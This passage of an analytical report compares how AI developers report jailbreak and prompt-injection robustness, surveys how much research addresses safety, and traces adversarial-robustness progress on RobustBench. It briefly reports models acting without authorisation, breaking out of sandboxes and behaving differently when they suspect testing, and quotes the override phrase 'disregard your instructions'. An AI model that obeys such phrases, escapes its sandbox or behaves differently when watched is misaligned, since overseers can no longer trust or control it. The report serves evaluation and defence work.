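OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on fixed sets of jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several messages, and prompt injection. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also covers jailbreaks and prompt injection. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

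That reduces the failure rate almost five-fold, from 41% to 8.5%. The improvement would be smaller against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would fall from over 99% to 59%. The real figures are probably lower for both models, for the reason given above, but how much lower can't be calculated from the refusal rate per request.

Meta tests the same two kinds of attack. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives results for jailbreaks, and for misuse and prompt injection when the model works as an agent. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July 2026, gives results from the same agent tests on the newer version.

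Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports content-safety results as percentage-point changes from an earlier model, based on automated tests rather than human red-teaming. A one-point improvement could mean the failure rate fell from 40% to 39% or from 2% to 1%, so the change alone can't show whether a model is safe enough for a particular job.

Google DeepMind refers readers to separate safety reports for its full results. One of these, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), mainly covers severe risks: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. Prompt injection isn't a main subject, although Google continuously runs adaptive attacks against Gemini to make it more resistant. Google's public evidence may therefore understate how much testing it does.

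| Developer and model | Tests reported | Attempts | Outside testers | Outside results in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Misuse and prompt injection | 1 and 15 on one benchmark, for Opus 5 | Frontier Design, METR | UK AI Security Institute on Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Misuse and prompt injection | Cyber refusal rate is per request | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Irregular | The institute on GPT-5.5; Irregular on Astra |
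| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Misuse and prompt injection | 15 in a comparison that Anthropic published, for Muse Spark | Gray Swan, in that comparison | Only through that comparison |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Misuse and prompt injection | One rate per test | Third parties with early access | None known |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | Automated content safety | Change from an earlier model | Gray Swan, on Gemini 3 Pro | Only in coverage of a rival's release |

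The Google and xAI documents are the oldest in the table, and either company may have reported more about later models. The OpenAI entry is also slightly out of date, because Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a model newer than either OpenAI document.

The last column shows whether outsiders published, not whether they were free to. A tester who published a favourable result might have needed permission to publish an unfavourable one. The UK institute's account of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions is stronger evidence of independence because it embarrassed the developer.

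Outside testers don't necessarily test robustness, so a developer can name several respected testers and still have nobody outside check its defences against prompt injection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Frontier Design and METR examined the model before release, but METR's published findings on Anthropic's models often concern how capable or well-behaved they are without an attacker. The UK institute and Apollo Research contributed to OpenAI's tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends.

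Reporting has improved since early 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a safety report, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. All five companies now publish some documentation, but publication alone doesn't show how hard the attackers tried.

### Agents and company-wide transparency

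Most people use a model through a product built around it, such as a browser assistant or coding agent, and the Opus 4.6 results show how much that can change the risk. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them (83%) and no information about outside testing for 23 (77%).

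The index counts agents, so a company with several products counts more than once. As with the summaries of medical devices, a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Some of the 25 agents rely on a model whose card includes robustness results, but those results can't replace a test of the finished agent, because the agent's builder decides what the agent reads and which tools it can use.

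*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from stricter indicators and newly added companies, so the lower average doesn't prove that individual developers became more secretive.

This index is only a rough guide to robustness testing, because many of its indicators cover other matters, such as training data and computing power. xAI scored 14, yet its later card for Grok 4.20 gives an absolute success rate for prompt injection, which Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro omits. The bank would learn more from the relevant page of a system card than from either company's total score.

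### What outside testers have found

The best evidence that safeguards have become harder to defeat comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase in effort.

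The institute had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found large differences between developers and between kinds of harmful request. Seven hours is a serious obstacle for a curious amateur, but not for an organised group that could reuse the jailbreak for months. The comparison covers only two models and one well-guarded subject, so it isn't an industry average.

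In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against malicious cyber use. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. The test came before the new training that OpenAI credits for Astra's higher refusal rate. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, based on both its own and outside testing.

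The institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra don't settle whether that is true. The model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, but it lacked the public version's safeguards. The result therefore measures what an attacker could gain by defeating those safeguards, not how difficult they are to defeat.

On prompt injection, the trend depends on the developer. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results from a benchmark in which each attacker had up to 15 attempts:

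| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Meta | Not given | Muse Spark: 16.5% |

Anthropic's rate fell by almost two-thirds, while OpenAI's barely changed. Anthropic published these figures and had a commercial reason to show a benchmark on which its model came first. Gray Swan, an outside firm, ran the benchmark, which makes the ranking more credible, but Anthropic may have trained its models against similar attacks. The figures are from July 2026, before Astra.

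Attackers given one attempt succeeded against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. At that rate, the 100 attacks a year on the bank's public agent would cost it about $1,000 instead of $500,000, and its $200,000 defence would no longer be worth buying. But the bank would be relying on its attackers being no better than those in the benchmark, and on not changing the agent in ways that make it easier to fool.

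The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update by international experts led by Yoshua Bengio, also found that prompt injection succeeded less often over time. Skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The full *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the following February, concluded that harmful outputs had become harder to obtain but that safeguards still had significant limitations.

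Tests may soon become less informative because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic accepts that this makes their behavior in use harder to predict. If a model resists an attack partly because the scenario looks staged, the same hidden instructions could succeed more often in a real email.

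### How much should developers publish?

The case for withholding details is strongest when a weakness has not been fixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an account of the model's ability to find unknown flaws in other people's software. The company explains that it left out technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems that people use. The same reasoning applies to a working jailbreak, which thousands of people could copy on the day it was published.

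Keeping a test's attacks secret can also make the test better. A developer that knows the exact attacks in a benchmark can train its model to resist those and still leave it vulnerable to similar ones, so a hidden set of attacks stays useful for longer.

These are arguments for keeping methods secret, but developers often withhold results too. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and said its safeguards were just as robust. The drop could mean fewer false alarms, which would be good for users, or it could mean that more harmful requests get through. Distinguishing between these explanations requires attack success rates for both versions, measured with the same budget.

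Withholding attack success rates probably does more to keep customers uninformed than to hold back attackers. Published rates would help attackers somewhat by showing which developer's model is the easiest target, but attackers can find that out with little effort by trying several models. A bank choosing a supplier would have to hire its own red team, and many developers' terms may restrict what that team can do.

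The institute's report of its GPT-5.5 finding is a workable compromise. The institute named the model and the kind of harm, and stated how many of the queries the jailbreak worked on, without explaining how to repeat it. Its comparison of the ten-minute and seven-hour models is less useful to a buyer because the institute didn't name them. It could have named them with little downside once the developers had fixed the problem.

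Meta has promised to publish how it tested its models, where the tests fell short and how it closed the gaps. Anthropic redacts parts of some documents, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions. Readers who know that something is missing can at least ask an auditor to look at it.

A useful minimum for robustness reporting would be the forbidden outcomes, the number of scenarios, attack success rates at one, ten and 100 attempts, the safeguards in place, and who carried out the attacks. Developers could report all of this without publishing the attacks. They could give the attacks to a government institute or an auditor, who would repeat a sample and publish whether the reported rates were correct.

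Test results alone don't show whether a model was safe to release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's decisions about danger thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes" and asks what score on the biological tests would have changed the decision. Robustness tests have the same problem. If a developer reports that attackers succeed 8.5% of the time but didn't commit to a maximum beforehand, it can call almost any result acceptable.

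## What share of machine learning research concerns security and robustness?

About 1.4% of the papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026 were mainly about robustness to attack, red-teaming or safeguards. In the last three of those years, the share was about 2%. Both figures are probably too low, because they seem to leave out much of the older work on robustness. Even so, security and robustness are a small part of AI research by every broad count.

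### AI safety among all AI articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University searches a database of hundreds of millions of academic articles for work on AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, but safety made up only about 2% of all AI research. Safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so their share of AI citations is higher, at about 3.5%.

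ETO defines AI safety as research on making AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with as few harmful side effects as possible. This includes robustness to adversarial inputs, distribution shift and corrupted data, as well as explainability, bias, alignment and cooperation between people and machines. Robustness is only one of ten topics on ETO's list, so its share of research must be well below the total for AI safety.

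The definition excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, which probably leaves out many papers on membership inference. It also rightly excludes research that uses AI to catch network intruders, since that research protects networks rather than models.

ETO trained a classifier because there were too many articles to read. Staff first labelled a sample by hand. The team then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, then trained the classifier on those labels.

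ETO warns that the classifier produces some false positives. These matter because safety articles are rare, just as false positives matter in scans of agent tools because what they look for is also rare. If the classifier found 90% of real safety articles and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, a reported share of 2% would mean a true share of only 1.1%.

### How a field can quadruple and keep its share

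Growth of 312% means that output in the last year was 4.12 times that of the first. A topic can grow this much without gaining any ground. If it goes from 1,000 articles to 4,000 while the whole field goes from 50,000 to 200,000, its share is 2% at both ends. In general, the share changes by this factor:

growth of the topic ÷ growth of the whole field

According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, while AI safety research grew by 315%. Safety's share of AI research must therefore have risen by a factor of about 1.9 (4.15 ÷ 2.21).

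The 2% hides this rise because it pools six years. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, out of roughly 1.2 million on AI. If both numbers grew at a steady rate, the yearly figures would look like this:

| | 2017 | 2022 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 2,200 | 9,100 | 30,000 |
| All AI articles | 130,000 | 287,000 | 1,200,000 |
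| Share | 1.7% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

The yearly numbers are estimates based on the totals and growth rates. The pooled share is 2.5% instead of 2%, probably because the published totals are rounded. "Still only 2%" therefore describes the whole period fairly but is misleading for its last year.

Subtracting one edition's total from the next doesn't give a reliable figure for 2023. The share of safety articles with American authors fell from 40% to 30% between the two editions, although five of the six years they cover are the same. One new year could hardly have caused such a fall, so the underlying data or the way ETO assigns countries probably changed too.

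### Papers at three conferences

In a newer count, from 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

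| Year | Share on safety | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The last percentage excludes NeurIPS 2026, which hasn't taken place yet. This probably makes little difference, because the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers.

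Most of these papers aren't about security or robustness. The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 subtopics, and the largest were interpretability, meaning research into how models work inside (657 papers), and training models to behave as intended (457). Three subtopics are close to the subject here:

| Subtopic | Papers | Share of all 55,794 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 0.5% |
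| Red-teaming | 286 | 0.5% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 0.4% |
| Together | 783 | 1.4% |

Adding the 53 papers on monitoring would raise the share only to 1.5%. The choice of years matters more, because the 1.4% figure, like ETO's 2%, pools several years.

Security and robustness papers made up between 1.7% and 2.4% of the 33,133 papers the conferences accepted from 2024 to 2026. Only 215 safety papers of any kind date from before 2024, so at least 568 of the 783 security and robustness papers, and at most all of them, are from 2024 or later. If the mix of subtopics in 2026 matched the overall mix, the share that year would be about 2.8%.

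For 2023, the last year both counts cover, the conference figure of 1.5% is close to ETO's 2%, but largely by coincidence. ETO's wider range of topics raises its share, while its denominator lowers the share because it includes all AI research in English, even papers that apply standard methods to other fields.

The two counts can classify the same research differently. ETO's definition would include a paper on whether the bank's loan model discriminates against women, and another on how the model performs in a recession. In the conference count, the first would fall under ethics and fairness, and the second probably under reliability.

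The conference count also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and security conferences. Omitting security conferences matters most, because many researchers who attack and defend models publish there.

### The missing papers of 2019

The count of nine safety papers in 2019 is suspiciously low, because adversarial examples were already a busy topic. Carlini (2018), a reading list that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini last updated in November 2019, links to a separate list of more than 1,000 papers on them. If the three conferences had accepted one in 20 of those papers in 2019, they would have published more than 50 on adversarial examples alone.

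Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning, all published at four security conferences between 2019 and 2021. For the same three years, the conference count includes only 66 safety papers of any kind among the 11,044 accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The machine learning conferences are much larger and are unlikely to have published less on the subject, so the count is probably too low.

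The most likely explanation is how the model sorted the papers. The safety class covers risks from frontier models and misalignment. A 2019 paper about stickers that fool a road-sign classifier fits neither, so the model probably put most such papers in the reliability class, or even under general capabilities. The team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning, so anyone could test this by searching the 2019 papers outside the safety class for the word "adversarial".

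Counting some robustness papers as safety papers would hardly change the 8.3% for 2026, but it could greatly change the trend. Under the current classification, safety's share rose 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. If 50 robustness papers from 2019 were moved into the safety class, that year's share would be 2.2% instead of 0.3%, and the rise would be less than four-fold. Moving some 2026 papers as well would make the rise larger than that.

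A count using a different method also points to a slower rise. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences, including the same three. This term covers security and safety but also privacy, fairness and transparency.

| | 2019 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI papers, six conferences | 329 | 1,278 | 3.9-fold |
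| Safety papers, three conferences | 9 | 370 | 41-fold |
| All accepted papers, three conferences | 2,701 | 8,905 | 3.3-fold |

Responsible AI papers grew only slightly faster than the three main conferences. This comparison is rough because two of the other three conferences specialise in ethics and fairness and may have grown at a different pace. But the two counts are much closer in 2024 than in 2019, which suggests that part of the 41-fold growth comes from researchers changing subject. A researcher who made image classifiers robust in 2019 might now study jailbreaks of language models, and a model that looks for frontier risks will classify only the jailbreak work as safety.

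Keyword counts can also be unreliable. Stanford HAI reports that the share of papers on responsible AI fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS between 2023 and 2024, but rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. Researchers submit to both conferences, so their interests are unlikely to have shifted that far in opposite directions within a year.

Security and robustness together probably made up more than the roughly 2% of research at the three conferences in 2024 suggested by the three subtopics, and less than the 8% to 9% that Stanford's count gives for all of responsible AI. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because responsible AI also includes fairness, privacy and transparency, which are large topics in themselves.

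### Robustness as a topic of its own

The best historical study of robustness research, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), uses a map of science that groups papers into clusters by which papers cite each other, and it doesn't depend on whether a paper calls itself safety research. Toner and Acharya worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose staff later helped write ETO's definition.

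They searched for keywords such as "adversarial example" and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one and at least half were about AI. Reading titles cut these to 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of random samples and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, three of them on robustness:

| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
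|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors, with some AI for cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verification, with some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |

The three clusters contain 6,154 papers, about 5,600 of which would be relevant. Clusters made up mostly of AI papers contain more than 1.9 million papers, so robustness papers make up about 0.3% of them. All eight safety clusters together account for 0.8%.

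The 0.3% is low partly because of the method. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift" as a keyword because researchers use it across so much of machine learning. They also didn't count relevant papers scattered among other clusters. And the 1.9 million papers include many from before robustness was a topic. The robustness clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014, and grew slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from around 2017. Little can therefore be inferred about growth from the difference between this 0.3% and the 1.4% at the conferences.

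The clusters are more useful for showing what robustness researchers studied. Nearly three-quarters of the papers were in the cluster on adversarial examples. Two papers, from 2014 and 2015, had started work on the topic by showing that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misread an image, in one case labelling a school bus an ostrich.

In Microsoft's 2020 interviews, far more industry organisations feared poisoning than adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. This is plausible, though a topic can also attract more papers because it is easier to study. Anyone can download a public set of images and try to fool a classifier, whereas a realistic poisoning experiment requires retraining the model for each attempt.

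Interest later spread to other problems. ETO's notable clusters of safety research include data poisoning and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data). Both are closer to the problems of the bank and the hospital than slightly altered photographs are.

Research on adversarial examples has kept growing. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports more than 3,000 attack and defence preprints since the first survey of the subject. Nicholas Carlini's list of adversarial example papers had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It had grown by an average of roughly 2,200 papers a year since late 2019.

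A group at Waseda University in Tokyo has continued the list with a classifier trained on the original entries. By 1 September 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers in just under a year. The real increase may be a little smaller, because the new list includes any paper that the classifier scores at 40% or higher.

The list contains far more papers than the 298 on adversarial robustness that the conference count includes over eight years. Many preprints never reach a top conference, but the size of the gap is another sign that the conference count uses a narrow definition of the topic.

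Even this long list is small compared with AI research as a whole. If all 13,697 papers had appeared between 2017 and 2022, they would have made up only 1.1% of the 1.2 million AI articles from those years. Many appeared later, so the real share was lower, unless a great many papers on adversarial examples were never posted as preprints. All these figures count papers, so a paper that breaks a defence counts as much as one that builds a working defence.

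### What companies publish

Most safety papers at the conferences come from universities and organisations other than Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the roughly 2,300 papers with retrievable text, 107 have an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. About nine in ten therefore have no author from any of the three, or more if some papers have authors from more than one of them.

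Companies devote a larger share of their published work to safety than universities do. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 1,178 of the papers (12.5%) as research on safety and reliability.

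The team then divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so that a company with two of ten authors received a fifth of a paper:

| | Safety and reliability | All generative AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 255 | 1,527 | 17% |
| Six universities | 438 | 3,578 | 12% |

One table in the paper appears to give lower totals for all generative AI, 1,272 and 3,140. These totals are consistent with the rest of the paper only if they exclude the safety papers, and dividing by them would inflate the shares to 20% and 14%.

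These shares are far above ETO's 2% because they cover a different topic and a different set of papers. "Safety and reliability" includes work on measuring what models can do, and the 11 institutions are among the most active in the field. Their papers on generative AI are weak evidence about research at the thousands of other universities and companies that publish on AI.

The study also doesn't count security and robustness research separately. One of its eight categories, "privacy and security", includes adversarial attacks, poisoning and stolen weights, but also methods for keeping personal data private. Tests of whether a model copes with minor changes fall under "testing and evaluation". That category and alignment dominate the companies' output. According to Strauss and colleagues, research on the safety of agents was notably absent, although companies were already building many agents.

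For an informal count in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the titles which were about safety. He found that the safety share had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind.

These trends are fragile. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so relabelling one post in an average year would move that year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke acknowledges that a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in an index of papers, and that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly do.

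Anthropic's decline may also come from where it publishes. One commenter on a copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* noted that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment site, which the count missed. Another argued that Google DeepMind looks worse because it publishes so much on the natural sciences.

### Work that companies keep to themselves

The same commenter objected more generally that companies publish little of their capability research, which aims mainly to make models do more, work better or cost less. A new training method may be worth billions to a competitor. A paper on a new kind of attack is usually worth much less to them, and publishing it may improve the company's reputation.

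Companies appear to have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a *Financial Times* report that the company had slowed the release of its research to protect its competitive position. Some universities also published less, however, so secrecy can't be the only cause.

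If a company stops publishing capability research, safety's share of its papers rises without any extra work on safety. Let p be safety's share of published work and k how many times more likely the company is to publish a piece of safety research than a piece of any other research. Safety's share of all the research is then:

p / (p + k(1 − p))

For the companies' published share of 17%, the result depends heavily on k:

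| Safety research is | Share of all research |
|---|---|
| As likely to be published | 17% |
| Twice as likely | 9% |
| Three times as likely | 6% |
| Ten times as likely | 2% |

Outsiders don't know k, so the published 17% is compatible with a very wide range of effort. That figure is more likely too high than too low.

For security alone, the direction of the error is less clear, because companies also keep much of this work private. They have good reasons not to describe how they protect their weights or detect attacks. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers about moderation and filtering in their collection, although most large chatbots rely on both. A count of papers would also miss nearly all the work of the product engineers Anthropic moved to security in 2026.

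Staff numbers avoid this problem but are hard to get. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives rough upper limits on the share of staff who work on safety teams at five large AI companies, ranging from 1% to 5%. The review uses only public information, and its team spent about two hours on each entry.

These percentages are also hard to interpret because they are shares of all staff, including salespeople, lawyers and engineers who never do research. If a fifth of the staff were researchers and the safety team made up 3% of all staff, safety would account for 15% of the research staff. People could therefore use the same 3% to argue that a company neglects safety or that it doesn't.

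The numerator is just as uncertain. Arb Research excludes work on misuse from its definition of safety, so people who defend a chatbot against jailbreaks may not count. It also estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work "in some sense" on adjusting models after their main training to improve their behavior. This work makes models both safer and more pleasant to use, and counting it as safety could easily double a company's figure.

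A company could instead publish how much computing power its researchers use for security and robustness, which would show how it divides one of its scarcest resources. OpenAI's figure for the computing power used by its monitoring doesn't show this, because it covers running models safely rather than research. To publish a research figure, a company would first have to decide how to classify a training run that teaches a model both to write better code and to ignore instructions hidden in code.

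## Has robustness improved as fast as capability?

Robustness has improved more slowly than capability on the measure with the longest comparable record. The earliest defended model on a public leaderboard, from 2018, classified 44% of a set of small images correctly when an attacker could make tiny changes to them. The best model reached 74% in 2024, and by July 2026 the leaderboard had no newer entry. Without an attacker, the best models have classified more than 99% of the same images correctly since 2019. The evidence on language models is less complete, partly because many defences that look strong in tests fail once the attacker adapts to them.

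### How RobustBench scores a model

The leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, which people rarely notice. A model gets credit for a picture only if it gives the right answer for every version the attacker could make:

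robust accuracy = share of test pictures x for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with all |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

Here f is the model, y is the correct class and δ is the attacker's change. The limit is 8/255 because the formula uses colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

Even if the attacker moves only in whole steps, a picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, so nobody can check them all. RobustBench instead runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counts the pictures on which all four fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this result is an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four fail.

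RobustBench lowers a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack. One 2024 model scored 75.3% against AutoAttack, which would rank it first, but a stronger attack cut its score to 73.1%, and it now ranks second. Another model's score fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

The leaderboard also excludes some kinds of defence, including those that add randomness to the model's calculations. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that such defences often make attacks harder to compute without making the model much more robust. Excluding them makes the scores more reliable, but the ranking could also omit a randomised defence that works.

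### Progress since 2018

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary ones, which have no defence against attacks. In the table below, the last column comes from his data and the other figures from RobustBench:

| Year | Highest robust accuracy so far | Same model without an attacker | Best ordinary model without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
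| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | 99.4% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |

The defences clearly help, since the undefended model that RobustBench lists for comparison gets 94.8% of pictures right without an attacker but none under attack. But progress has slowed, with the record for accuracy under attack rising by 22 percentage points between the 2018 paper and October 2020 and by only eight in the nearly four years after that.

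The error rate under attack roughly halved, from 56% to 26%, while the error rate without an attacker fell 13-fold, from 6.4% to 0.5%. Robust accuracy gained more percentage points than ordinary accuracy, about 30 compared with six, but that comparison is misleading because ordinary accuracy had so little room to rise. The 2018 figure for ordinary accuracy, 93.6%, is probably too low, since Bunzel elsewhere gives 96% for a network published in 2016. Starting from 96%, the error rate without an attacker still fell eight-fold.

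Recent tests of capability show much faster progress. The non-profit ARC Prize reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 3.0% of the abstract puzzles in its ARC-AGI-2 test in May 2025, and that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% in July 2026. The failure rate fell 13-fold in 14 months.

This comparison is rough, because a percentage point on puzzles isn't equivalent to one on pictures. Developers have also put far more computation into capability. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that training its model, which holds the CIFAR-10 record, took more than 10²¹ calculations. By the paper's method, Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10²², up to 40 times as many.

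The biggest difference between the tests is that AutoAttack searches for the input changes that make each particular model fail, while the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 don't change from model to model. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 would also be lower if someone picked new puzzles for each model by looking for ones it failed.

The lack of new entries since 2024 may also mean that researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models. Still, the numbers show that worst-case robustness remains unsolved even on an easy task, so developers can't assume that models will become robust as they become more capable.

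### Why the gap has stayed open

Most of the models on RobustBench use adversarial training, in which a model learns from new adversarial examples generated throughout training. Turning a picture into an adversarial example usually takes ten steps. Each step nudges every colour value in the direction that most increases the model's error, then pulls back any value that has moved past the allowed limit. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a round of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training. Adversarial training also needs far more data, and their record model used 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to CIFAR-10's own.

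Researchers trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. The predicted plateau is very uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond any model they trained. But they also used the formulas to find a more efficient balance of model size and data, and beat the previous record with it.

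Part of the remaining gap comes from the test, because some attacked pictures no longer show the original object and a few clearly show a different one. The team that built the record model had three of its members and GPT-4 check the 2,629 attacked pictures that the model misclassified, and used their answers to class 727 as invalid. Without these, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The human panel was small and not very independent. Even if all the judgments were right, the model would still fail on about a fifth of the valid pictures.

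Salvatore and colleagues suggest a geometric reason why small changes to a picture can fool a network. They considered all the pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat", including those that look like noise to a person. In an undefended network, this region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, whereas real pictures of one class vary in only about 20. Almost any picture is therefore close to the "cat" region, and a small change can move it inside. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the best had far more than the roughly 20 of real pictures.

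This fits the slow progress, but a correlation across 18 networks can't show that the size of the regions causes the weakness. The team's simplified mathematical model doesn't fully explain the weakness either. In that model, the squared distance from a random picture to a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region fills the space, but the attacker can change a picture by a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.

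Companies also have little reason to pay for this kind of robustness. Bunzel found that 41 defended CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models with the same architecture. The record holder makes mistakes on 6.3% of unaltered pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. With p as the share of inputs that are attacks, as in Raff and colleagues' comparison, the two make equally many mistakes when:

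0.005(1 − p) + p = 0.063(1 − p) + 0.263p

This gives p ≈ 0.073, so the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes unless more than about 7% of its inputs are attacks, far more than most businesses would expect. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious.

### Defences that fail when the attacker adapts

In a fixed test, researchers try a list of known attacks on a defended model. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and tries to get around it. Suppose the bank trains its public agent to ignore any message containing "disregard your instructions". The agent would pass a fixed test made up of such messages, but an applicant who reworded the request might still succeed.

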